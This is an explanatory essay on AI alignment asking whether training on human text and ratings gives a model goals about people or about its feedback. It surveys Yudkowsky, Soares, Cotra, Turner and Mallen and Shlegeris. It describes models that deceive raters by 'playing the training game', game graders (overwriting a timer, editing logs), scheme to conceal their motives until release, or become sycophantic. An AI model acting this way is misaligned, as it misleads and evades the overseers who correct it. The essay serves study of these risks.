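# Does training on human data give an AI goals about humans, or only about feedback?

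## Why might training on human data give an AI goals about humans, and what is the reply?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. A misaligned AI pursues other goals. Much of the older literature is about what a very capable misaligned AI would do to people. The usual answer is that it would kill them as a side effect of pursuing its goals, because most of the goals it could have give no weight to humans. We call this the indifference thesis.

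Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gave the best-known statement of the view that an AI could be indifferent to humans in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. The AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it has other uses for your atoms. This view draws on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis shows only that an indifferent superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly everything) is possible. To conclude that one is likely, we need a further premise about which goals real training tends to produce.

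It isn't obvious that an AI's indifference to humans would be lethal, since most people are indifferent to ants and leave most ants alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argues that it could be, because living things contain energy that an AI with large projects can use. The rest of the universe holds vastly more energy, but the AI can take both, provided the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it uses. And if the AI encloses the sun to collect its light, the Earth freezes, whether or not the AI wanted anything on it. Soares also gives a motive unrelated to energy. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first.

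He also has an answer for those who hope the AI would keep us around to trade with. Horse numbers collapsed when the car arrived, and the horses that remain owe their lives largely to people who enjoy having horses. An AI that could rearrange our matter into a better trading partner would need some similar fondness to refrain. All this is conditional, as Soares himself stresses. It tells us what follows if the AI does not care, and leaves open whether it would. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected beneath the post that sparing humanity would cost so little that even a faint preference could settle the matter.)

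### How developers make a language model

Yudkowsky wrote that line before anyone had built anything like today's language models. Critics think the way developers now build AI undermines the indifference thesis.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. The Chinese lab DeepSeek pretrained its model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. At this stage, the network learns about humans by predicting what they wrote. Suppose the text includes a forum post by someone worried about a mole on his arm. To predict how the thread continues, the network has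 to learn how frightened people write and what others tend to tell them.

But humans did not write all of the training text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists both public material from the internet and synthetic data that other models generated.

A pretrained network continues text, so if it is given a question about a mole, it may well produce more questions about moles instead of an answer. Developers therefore fine-tune it on sample exchanges in which an assistant responds well. The network still learns by predicting tokens, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. People write these examples or decide which model-written ones to train on.

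Developers next train the model on scores. In the classic method, a human rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters are slow and expensive, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their picks and score the main model's outputs in bulk. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) described it as the cornerstone of aligning the leading models of the time, and much of the argument about AI goals is still based on this picture of training.

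Training connects the model to the human only indirectly. It adjusts the model using a network's estimate of what a rater would prefer. The rater judges a piece of text about the mole and cannot find out what happened to the man's arm.

Much recent training involves people even less directly in scoring. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two newer kinds of scoring. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer against a known solution, and developers reward the model for passing. For open-ended tasks, they use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. Another language model applies the criteria one by one, and the results are combined into a single score. A rubric for medical questions might include "advises the user to see a doctor if the mole has changed". Human ratings, reward models, automatic checks and rubric scores are all feedback signals, meaning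 anything in training that scores the model's output.

For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek dropped the older kind of reward model, which needed extensive human annotation. The model itself now judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. According to the *DeepSeek-V4* report, this takes "only a minimal set" of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3. GLM-5's criteria for chat, for example, include creativity and consistency over a long dialogue.

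Labs still use human ratings. *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists people's pairwise preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists, and Anthropic still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The rubric survey warns that labs only partly document these practices, so outsiders can't tell precisely how the mix of methods has changed.

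Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on pleasing anyone, so training on a million test results is less likely to give a model goals about people than training on a million attempts to please a rater. If human data does give an AI goals about humans, more of that effect now has to come from the text it is trained on.

### The human-data objection and the reply

The human-data objection is the claim that an AI trained on human text and ratings will have goals about humans, so the indifference thesis does not apply to it. Quintin Pope made an early version of this objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Yudkowsky had pointed out that the space of possible minds is enormous and that humans occupy a tiny corner of it. Pope answered that AI systems should also occupy a small corner, near ours, because they learn mostly from what we have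 written.

The fullest statement of this argument may be the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* The essay grants that orthogonality is true in the abstract but denies that it tells us much about the systems developers are building. It argues that to predict human language well, a network must learn not only what words literally mean but also that a promise binds the speaker, that an accusation calls for a response, and that an excuse accepts a standard while claiming an exception to it. The network therefore acquires a sense of human norms in the same process that makes it competent. On this account, later training selects among tendencies that the network already has from pretraining. The essay suggests that indifference to human norms "may not be possible" for a system whose skill consists in activating them.

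If this argument is right, it still applies when grading is automated, because it depends on pretraining and hardly at all on ratings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, and that later training probably selects one or more of these personas. Researchers at Anthropic call a similar idea the persona selection model. In a post on the company's Alignment Science blog, they compare a language model to an actor or author who can produce a huge cast of characters, including the assistant that users meet.

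In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise this objection against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced humans who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could act only through the genome, which holds none of what an organism learns in its lifetime, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think upbringing is a closer parallel, since you can predict fairly reliably what someone will think of lending at interest if they were raised in a culture that universally regards it as immoral. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and a chatbot's antisemitic outbursts as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues think all of these behaviours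 look distinctly human.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection on their book's website, in *If AIs are trained on human data*. They grant that human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but think "this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with typos corrected, instead of the works of Shakespeare. The monkeys' chances improve astronomically but remain hopeless. Human data makes concepts such as love and kindness "more salient" to an AI, because knowing about them helps it predict text. But what the AI steers toward depends on complicated internal machinery, and the resulting drives may be only tenuously related to those concepts. Other pessimists add that scoring doesn't fix this, because a goal about ratings can earn the same scores as a goal about people. Ngo and colleagues expect training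 to favour whichever goals correlate most consistently with reward, whatever the model understands about its developers' wishes. Even an AI that did come to care about people would have to care in exactly the right way, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "a narrow target".

The monkey analogy doesn't settle much. It correctly shows that a vast improvement in the odds can still leave them terrible, but monkeys type at random and AI training does not. Barnett and colleagues' central argument is that training follows its data closely. The analogy only illustrates the reply's two main claims, so the reply needs separate evidence that the target is very narrow and that an AI's drives will diverge from the human concepts it learned.

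The objection also has a gap, because a model could inherit humanlike motives without caring about humans. Ambition and spite are humanlike motives, and plenty of ambitious people care very little about strangers. Most of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is about whether models resemble humans, not whether they care about them. They partly acknowledge this difficulty, and reply that if we would accept the creation of superintelligent humans, we should presumably accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. But not everyone would accept the creation of superintelligent humans. The Cosmos Institute essay concedes that models inherit "all of us", not just the best of us.

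### Mentioning people and caring about them

The phrase "goals about humans" is ambiguous, as three hypothetical AIs show. The test-passer wants as many programs as possible to pass their tests, and its goal doesn't involve people. The approval-seeker wants people to approve of what it does. Its goal does involve people, but it cares about their health and happiness only where these affect their approval. The carer gives some weight to how people's lives go.

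The test-passer fits the indifference thesis as Yudkowsky first put it, but the approval-seeker seems not to, and neither do many stranger cases. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that values us as historical relics, and say that this "would be horrible too". Such an AI could value us without caring what would be good for us.

An AI that cares about humans might want what its developers hoped for, or it might have only a slight or distorted concern for people. What the stranger ones would do is a separate problem. But an AI can have humanlike traits without caring about humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that gives all of our values a little weight from one that has picked up a few of them. Their example of the second kind has one drive resembling curiosity and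 another resembling conservationism. Observers might call it humane, but it might preserve a version of humanity that it had altered to suit its own preferences.

Human text and human ratings give an AI plenty of material for goals that mention people. The human-data objection therefore counts most clearly against the idea that the AI will be a test-passer, though less so as automatic checks take over more of the training. To show that the AI will be a carer, the objection's defenders have to show that a model that learns human norms also comes to be motivated by them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this. *Resources for Chapter 5* lists among their central points that AI is unlikely to care about us even a little, and that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

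The point about efficiency is a problem for the approval-seeker. If something other than a living person could supply the approval more efficiently, the AI would have no reason to keep people, and it would be indifferent to them even though its goal mentions them. The dispute is therefore partly over which of the three AIs our training methods tend to produce, and partly over whether people would fare any better under the approval-seeker than under the test-passer.

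## Can ratings distinguish a goal about people from a goal about ratings?

Even if developers who want the carer pay for as many human ratings as they like, the approval-seeker will earn the same ratings, and sometimes better ones. We can see why by following one answer about the mole from the man who asked to the network that replied.

### From the mole to the network

The man has an interest in not dying of skin cancer. A rater reads a reply to his question, judges whether it would serve him well, and marks it good or bad or picks it over another. The reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm uses the score to update the network. This causal chain has five links: the man's interests, the rater's judgment, the recorded rating, the reward model's score and the update. Rubrics replace some of the middle links, but the chain still ends in an update.

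Developers want the model to pursue the first link, the real interests of the people it serves. This is the intended goal. A model could instead pursue a later link, such as the rater's good opinion or a high recorded score. Each of these is a proxy goal, which earned high scores in training because it coincided with the intended goal there, but which differs from it elsewhere. While the links agree, sound advice pleases the rater, who scores it highly. A model aiming at any of the links then writes much the same advice and gets much the same update. The algorithm uses only the reply and its score, so it cannot favour one aim over another.

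Ratings can distinguish a goal about people from a goal about ratings when raters make predictable mistakes. In an invented example, a rater marks 100 replies good or bad and gets 10 wrong. Because she trusts a confident tone, she approves 10 breezy replies that tell people to forget about a mole that a dermatologist would want to see. A model that judges replies by people's real interests would match 90 of her ratings, while a model that predicts her ratings would match all 100, so training favours the second model. If she had made no mistakes, both would have matched all 100, and the outcome would have depended on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on one solution among several that fit the data equally well.

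An idealised learner weighs explanations by how probable they make the data. If ratings follow real interests with one random slip in ten, the probability of her exact 100 verdicts is 0.9^90 × 0.1^10, or about 8 in a quadrillion. If ratings follow her judgment, including her weakness for confidence, the probability is 1. This favours the second explanation by a factor of about 130 trillion, and another 100 ratings of the same kind would square that factor. If she made no mistakes, the factor would be 1, even after a million ratings. No real network weighs explanations like this, though a reward model comes fairly close, since its whole task is to predict ratings.

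The pattern in her mistakes matters. If she had slipped at random, because she was tired or hit the wrong key, a model could not have used knowledge of her psychology to predict which replies she would get wrong. Both models would then match her ratings on about 90 of every 100 new replies.

So more ratings of the same kind don't help, because they fit both goals where the rater is right and favour the goal about ratings where she is predictably wrong. Data would help if it covered cases where two links in the chain disagree and the score follows the earlier one. The developers could wait for the biopsy results and score the replies by those, or pay a dermatologist to review the breezy ones. The model that predicts the first rater would then do worse on the ten replies where it used to do better. But someone has to record the biopsy results too, and a goal about that record fits the new data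 as well as a goal about the man does. Better data can rule out one proxy goal after another and still leave a goal about the record at the end of the chain.

### Smiles and smiley faces

This debate began long before people rated chatbots. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed a way to make very capable machines love people. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because a "super-intelligent lawyer" could find loopholes in them, and preferred to shape the machines' goals. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine maximising average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die.

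Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a chapter he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. He asked whether such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

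In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from putting them in different categories. A superintelligence would notice that a molecular smiley isn't a face, but the category it learned from its examples might still include both. Suppose the examples were three smiles, marked positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked negative. None of them is a molecular smiley, so they are consistent with either counting one as a smile or not. Excluding it seems obvious to us because we know what we want the machine to do. Someone sorting paintings, by contrast, might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is made of paint.

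He backs this up with a count. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort those images into positive and negative is 2 raised to that number. Each labelled image rules out half of the ways that remain, but any realistic set of examples still leaves an astronomical number of them open. Yudkowsky concludes that learning from examples is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias. He also tells the story of an army network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks and turned out to have learned to spot cloudy days, because the tank photographs came from cloudy days. (He never found the original source and says that the story may not be true.)

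The count is correct but proves less than it seems to. It applies equally to photographs of cats and boats, and networks do learn to sort new ones much as we would. As Yudkowsky says, inductive bias mostly determines how a network generalizes, and in these cases it leads to good generalization.

Hibbard (2006) made a better reply than the charge of contradiction in a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that people constantly rely on agreeing with each other about what counts as what, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans. The consensus is clear that a molecular smiley is not a human. By then he had also given up hard-wiring and wanted the machine to keep relearning how to recognise people and their emotions. He has turned out to be right on the narrow point about categories, since today's language models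 can easily tell that a molecular smiley is not a happy person.

But Hibbard's revised proposal rewards the machine for people's agreement that something is happiness, and that agreement is a result of happiness, not happiness itself. Yudkowsky had seen an earlier version of this revision, and predicted that the machine would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. Hibbard's first proposal had rewarded smiles, which are only evidence of happiness. Yudkowsky also considered a machine that recognizes human smiles perfectly. It would behave well while it was weak, since it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was strong enough it would wire our faces into permanent smiles. This objection doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding our categories, so it also applies to language models that understand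 them very well.

### Strawberries and mass graves

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a page on Arbital, a wiki that covered AI alignment, gives the general version of this point. In its example, an AI's task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam. One person puts objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. In the title's metaphor, the developers mean to point at strawberries, and the finger is her opinion and her hand on the button. An AI that later makes a convincing plastic strawberry gets the button pressed, and so does one that builds a small robot to press it.

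Yudkowsky also argues that, for an AI that understands the whole chain of events behind the labels, the best explanation of them will always be "whatever gets the button pressed." This concept covers strawberries, because they get the button pressed, and it also covers everything later in the chain. If the woman slips on a banana peel and her finger lands on the button while the pedestal holds a scarf, the label fits the button concept but not the strawberry concept. Strictly, the button concept will be at least as good as any other, because the two fit equally well if nobody ever slips and nothing ever fools her.

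Letting the AI run experiments makes the problem worse. If it isn't sure whether the developers meant strawberries or button presses, it might press the button with the pedestal empty, and the system would record a positive example. Any test that runs through the button will favour the button, and adding a third person with an override only gives the AI one more person to fool. Yudkowsky therefore suggests remedies that avoid such tests. The AI could ask in words which concept the developers meant, stick to strawberries from the same supermarket as before, or use a learning method that forbids its concept of a strawberry from containing a hidden model of the woman. He worries that a forbidden concept would return in another form, but he doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Arbital's *Environmental goals* suggests fixing the goal in a training phase where the AI is passive and can't interfere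 with its signals. A companion page, Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes a small-scale test in which researchers give a learner the means to fool its own senses and see whether it still goes after the real object.

Yudkowsky also feared a delayed switch. An AI might understand only strawberries while its developers were training it, then work out the woman's psychology much later and change its behavior when it was already powerful. That order doesn't fit language models well, because their pretraining text is full of human psychology and, as Ngo and colleagues observe, they can describe at length how developers train neural networks. They have the concept of a rater before they receive any ratings. This makes a late switch less likely, but it also makes it less likely that a model will ever know about moles and nothing about raters.

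The argument from rater error is more serious. *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts it most bluntly. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their answers will include those errors, so a system that learns human feedback accurately learns a distorted account of what humans want. This is the patterned case from the illustration, where the rater falls for a confident tone. Ngo and colleagues expect a similar result. If supervisors often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, a model could learn the goal of being as convincing as possible, since that earns more reward than telling the truth. They cite experiments in which researchers put wrongly labelled examples into a model's prompt. Smaller models commonly ignored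 the false labels, while larger ones picked up the pattern and produced more falsehoods. This is good evidence that larger models can detect consistent errors, but it is little evidence about goals, because the labels were in the prompt and no training took place.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why even raters who make no mistakes wouldn't be enough to solve this. Imagine an AI that shows you pictures from various possible worlds and asks you to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is happening in a country the pictures don't show. You rank that world the same as an otherwise similar one without a genocide, though you haven't misjudged anything you saw. If a few pictures from other worlds show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, you rank those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that you prefer genocides to go unreported.

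Wentworth states the problem for an ideal reasoner. Let X stand for everything in the world that you care about, most of which you can't observe, and let u(X) be how much you value it. You never get to act on u(X) itself. You act on its expected value given what you have seen. Two people could therefore value quite different things and still make the same choices throughout their lives, provided that their expectations always ranked the options in the same order. You may care about the happiness of a stranger whom nothing you do will ever affect, and no record of your choices would reveal it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) discusses the general difficulty of reading values off behaviour as the "underdetermination problem". For Wentworth, what is missing is a kind of data, not an amount. (Some values lack even an object. If you care about the happiness of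 ghosts, there is nothing in the world for an AI to look after.)

Wentworth makes one major exception, for an AI that purely imitates humans. Such an AI has different problems, mostly our own shortcomings. A network that has only been pretrained roughly imitates human writing, so his argument barely applies to it until developers start training it to score well. This exception helps the version of the human-data objection that rests on pretraining.

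### Frogs

Philosophers of mind have long had a similar dispute. A frog snaps its tongue at passing flies, so presumably some state inside the frog registers them. Bergman lists the obvious candidates for what that state represents, which are a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving object. Another candidate is the pattern of light on the frog's retina, which comes between the fly and the brain. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, treats this as a separate problem. Choosing between fly, food and dark object already assumes that the state is about the thing in front of the frog. The distality problem is to explain why the state is about that thing rather than the pattern on the retina. The question about ratings resembles the distality problem, while Hibbard and Yudkowsky's quarrel over what counts as a smile resembles the problem of choosing between fly, food and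 dark object.

Teleosemantic theories say that what a mental state is about depends on its function, which comes from natural selection or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out how two of the best-known theories decide whether a state is about a distant thing or the nearby signals of it. Fred Dretske considered sea bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them down toward low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. He couldn't say whether the magnets' function is to indicate the mud or magnetic north, because the bacteria detect the mud only by way of magnetic north. The question is easier to settle for a creature that can detect something by several routes and keep learning new ones. No fixed list of nearby signals covers all the ways of setting off its inner state, so the distant thing is the only sensible candidate for what the state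 is about. Ruth Millikan looks at how the creature uses the state. A frog's tongue-snapping mechanism survived because it got food into the frog's ancestors, and retinal images don't feed frogs, so the state that triggers the snap is about food.

Millikan's test suggests that a model trained on scores acquires goals about scores, because the score plays the role that food plays for a frog. A frog that snaps at images goes hungry, but a reply that fools the rater strengthens the tendency that produced it just as much as a reply that helps the user. On Dretske's account, a language model's concept of a skin mole is plausibly about moles, because the model learns about them through textbooks, case reports and worried forum posts, and can go on to learn about them in new ways. But during reinforcement learning, ratings, tests and rubrics all reach the network through a single number, so having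 many sources doesn't obviously make the model's goals about people.

We shouldn't rely heavily on either theory. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus among philosophers is that nobody has convincingly solved this family of problems, although Garson defends Dretske's solution to distality. The starting point of the debate may be more useful to us than the proposed solutions. People must see chairs rather than patterns on their retinas, because they walk over and sit down. Although our only contact with the world is through our senses, our perceptions and goals are about things beyond them. *AGI Ruin* accepts this about human goals, but says nobody knows how to produce such goals deliberately by training on sense data and rewards.

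### How much the argument proves

The argument shows that high ratings don't guarantee the intended goal, but not that the intended goal is unlikely. When the raters are right, a model with the intended goal and a model that seeks high ratings score equally well, so their scores are no evidence for either goal. Ajeya Cotra's essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published on Cold Takes, describes three models that training could produce: one with the goals we want, one that seeks short-term approval, and one that performs well only to get later opportunities. If all three score equally well, other factors determine which one training produces, and pretraining on human text might favour the one we want.

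Where the raters are wrong, the intended goal is at a disadvantage, but it is less clear how much that matters. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) treat training as a process that strengthens whatever motivations lead to well-scored behaviour. They accept that a flawed reward counts against the motives developers intended, but stress that a model's starting tendencies also matter and that training stops well short of the highest possible score. Many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. My idealised learner is misleading here because it weighs every explanation from the outset, whereas a real model that never tries breezy reassurance never gets a reward for it.

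A third model, which the illustration left out, also matches all 100 ratings. It goes by people's real interests but also has a habit of approving anything that sounds confident. Mallen and Shlegeris allow for this combination of an intended motive and weaker, unintended ones that cover the cases where the intended motive alone would lose points. The third model would give some people bad advice about their moles, which is a serious fault, but it has no reason to deceive the rater, let alone replace her with something easier to please.

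*AGI Ruin* also argues, by analogy with evolution, that training a system hard on some measure doesn't give it the goal of maximising that measure. If so, we shouldn't expect training on ratings to produce a clean goal about ratings. Yudkowsky accepts this, and expects something stranger than a goal about ratings or a goal about people. But then the better fit of the rating-based goal, which the strawberry page emphasises, is weak evidence of what the AI will actually want.

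The third model is more plausible if the raters make many kinds of mistake. If their only weakness is a preference for confident answers, a model needs just one bad habit to match it. If the raters and graders go wrong in thousands of unrelated ways, a model would need thousands of habits, and it may be simpler for it to work out what the grader will like and do that. This is reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they are expected to score well with whatever does the grading. Mallen and Shlegeris think that varied training favors reward-seeking, since a reward-seeker can handle a new task for which the model has no ready-made habit. But they note that developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case a few habits would be enough. They also note that developers test a model before releasing it, often with measures that weren't used in training, so a model whose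 only goal is a high training score may not survive the tests.

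## Which proxy goals could human text and ratings produce?

Many different goals could have led an AI to score highly in training, and they involve people in very different ways. The AI's goal might be approval, or the score itself. It might be something that tended to come with high scores, much as people evolved to want sugar. The goal might also come from the text the AI learned to predict, before anyone scored its answers.

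### Approval and reward

The fullest argument that training produces a reward-seeker is in Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks until it can do scientific research by itself. Magma is racing to build the most powerful model it can and takes only the obvious safety measures. (Cotra doesn't claim that real companies will behave like this. She wants to know what would happen if they did.)

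Alex comes to understand its own training, partly because its work includes machine learning research and partly because Magma wants an assistant that knows what it is. Cotra compares Alex to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading. Whenever Alex knows the raters are wrong, an honest answer scores lower than the answer they expect. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by lying about heliocentrism.

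Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". Magma can hire more thoughtful raters or set traps for dishonest answers, but Alex then scores best by working out what those raters miss and which situations are traps. Honesty would score as well as this strategy only if training contained no case in which Alex could see that a lie would score higher. Cotra's argument assumes both that raters make mistakes and that Alex knows about its raters and can plan, which lets it exploit mistakes it has never met before.

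It is less clear what Alex would want. Cotra considers several readings of "maximize reward". Alex might care about the number recorded in Magma's data centre, about certain people entering a high number, or about those people believing it is doing a good job. It would not need people at all if it cared only about the number. If it cared about people's beliefs, it would need people who can hold beliefs, but it would have no reason to mind whether they are well or free. Cotra also thinks Alex might play the training game to serve an entirely different goal.

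Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the idea that selecting a model for high reward makes it want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. When you eat pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as that your friends are fun and the pizza shop is nearby. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward unless you were having them. Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater", which sounds much less like something an agent would want.

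Turner applies this to an AI that earns reward by putting trash in a can. The AI was attending to trash while it worked, so training strengthened its ways of dealing with trash. Later it discovers that a button delivers the reward. It has no particular motive to press the button, and it may have a motive not to, because pressing it would turn the AI into something that presses buttons and neglects trash. Turner also makes the same point about evolution that *AGI Ruin* makes. He adds that if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is equally selection for reaching red objects.

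In a comment beneath Turner's post, Paul Christiano answered that when the reward is imperfect, as it always is in practice, doing the task differs from getting the reward. A model that picks whatever it expects to score well will then earn more reward than one that tries to do the task, so he expected training to move toward the first kind of model. He asked why Turner wasn't equally surprised that GPT-3, an early language model, learned anything about the meanings of words when it could have stopped at statistical associations between them. He also thought humans were weak evidence, because a human brain does much more than learn from reward.

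Turner replied that a model that can predict how training will change it could avoid the experiences that would give it new goals. Another commenter objected that such a model would also predict the higher reward and pursue it. This is a good objection if the model plans by predicting reward, but developers don't usually train language models that way. Christiano's argument also depends on how often the task and the reward diverge. If they diverge very rarely, a finite amount of training may never turn a model whose goal is to do the task into one whose goal is the reward.

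Language models have already learned about reward from text when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their thoughts about it from the start. Turner accepts this in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). He has therefore given up an earlier argument, which assumed that an AI would acquire other goals long before it had any idea of reward, as children love their friends before they hear about dopamine. He adds that the text also describes clever AIs as always seeking reward, and that models may imitate this.

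He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless developers set out to make one. He thinks what people call reward hacking is nearly always an unintended way of satisfying the grader's checks, such as writing the expected answers into a program. He would change his mind only if a model chose reward without the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Satisfying the checks can be hard to distinguish from influencing the reward signal. One commenter recalled an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer to read zero.

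Turner's concession removes much of the reason to think a language model would never start to seek reward. It doesn't show that reward-seeking would come to dominate, since the model begins reinforcement learning with many other ideas that training could strengthen.

Wanting a high score also differs from acting as if graders were still keeping score. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) groups the two together but notes that they can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a man asks a released model about his mole, and nobody will score the answer. A model that wants a high score has nothing to gain by answering well, unless it suspects it is still in training. If it could get into the scoring program, it would give itself full marks. A model that acts as if graders were still scoring it would write the answer a rater would have liked, and would leave the scoring program alone wherever graders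 would have penalised tampering. That makes it easier to predict, although it keeps all of the raters' mistakes. It relies on its own idea of a rater, so it could behave in much the same way if no raters existed.

### How selection works on motives

Mallen and Shlegeris set out these rival predictions on a single causal diagram. For a coding agent, the diagram begins with the AI's actions, which affect how many tests its programs pass and how highly a reward model scores them. These two results make up the reward, which determines how much influence the AI's current motives will have after release. A motive has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the probabilities of the AI's actions. To see how well a motive would do in training, you find its aim on the diagram and ask whether an AI pursuing that aim would preserve the motive.

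A reward-seeker does well because it aims at the immediate cause of its selection. Other motives aim at a result of selection. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the far future has to get through training before it can make them, so it tries to score well. Mallen and Shlegeris call such an AI a schemer. A mixture of narrower motives can also do well if together they cover everything graders reward. Wanting programs to pass correct tests isn't enough by itself, because the AI could score higher by also passing faulty tests and pleasing the reward model.

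Mallen and Shlegeris's account also explains how a goal about praise could survive training. Developers tend to praise a model for the same good work that leads them to keep it, so an AI that wants praise will do well as long as it gets praise by working. They describe an AI that wants a high reward number in the log files. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training will favour it. If it learns to edit the log without changing the reward used in training, the edits won't help its motive survive. A proxy goal can therefore do well in training because the AI lacks the ability or access to pursue it except by doing good work.

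The possibility of schemers is a problem for the human-data objection, because a schemer may care about people only because they decide whether to release it. Human ratings could then select an AI whose goal, such as making paperclips, has nothing to do with humans. One argument that this is likely is that a huge number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, while there are relatively few versions of reward-seeking. But a schemer has to keep working out how behaving well now will help it make paperclips later, and training may favour a model that skips this reasoning. If the schemer only pursues reward in training, its goal of making paperclips may also fade from disuse, leaving a reward-seeker.

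Developers can expose reward-seekers with what Mallen and Shlegeris call "honest tests", in which they credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out. An AI that wants influence after release turns the offer down to avoid giving itself away. These tests could remove the more obvious reward-seekers and leave an AI that is better at hiding its motives. Reward-seekers also differ in how far ahead they look. In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), the AI safety group Redwood Research describes an AI that cares only about the return on its current action, not on the whole task. It would usually behave like any other reward-seeker but might be less likely to try to seize power.

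The selection model predicts which motives would do well in training, but several quite different motives do equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris allow that the order of events in training and the AI's starting tendencies may help decide among them. An AI that gets caught cheating a few times early on might never try a subtler cheat that would have been rewarded. This supports Turner, since such an AI could finish training without learning to seek reward for its own sake. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), acknowledges a more serious omission. The model doesn't account for an AI reflecting on its own motives, which could change them after training.

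### Tastes acquired in training

Sweetness was a good sign of calories for our ancestors, and getting enough calories helped them survive and have children. We still like sweetness now that it no longer guarantees calories, so people buy diet cola. Many pessimists expect AIs to similarly acquire tastes for whatever happened to go along with high scores in training.

If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, training will strengthen agreement, and the model may become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A reward-seeker would also be sycophantic as long as sycophancy earned reward. If raters started to mark flattery down, a reward-seeker that noticed the change would stop flattering them, while a model with agreement as a goal would continue until training weakened that goal. After release, there might be no more training.

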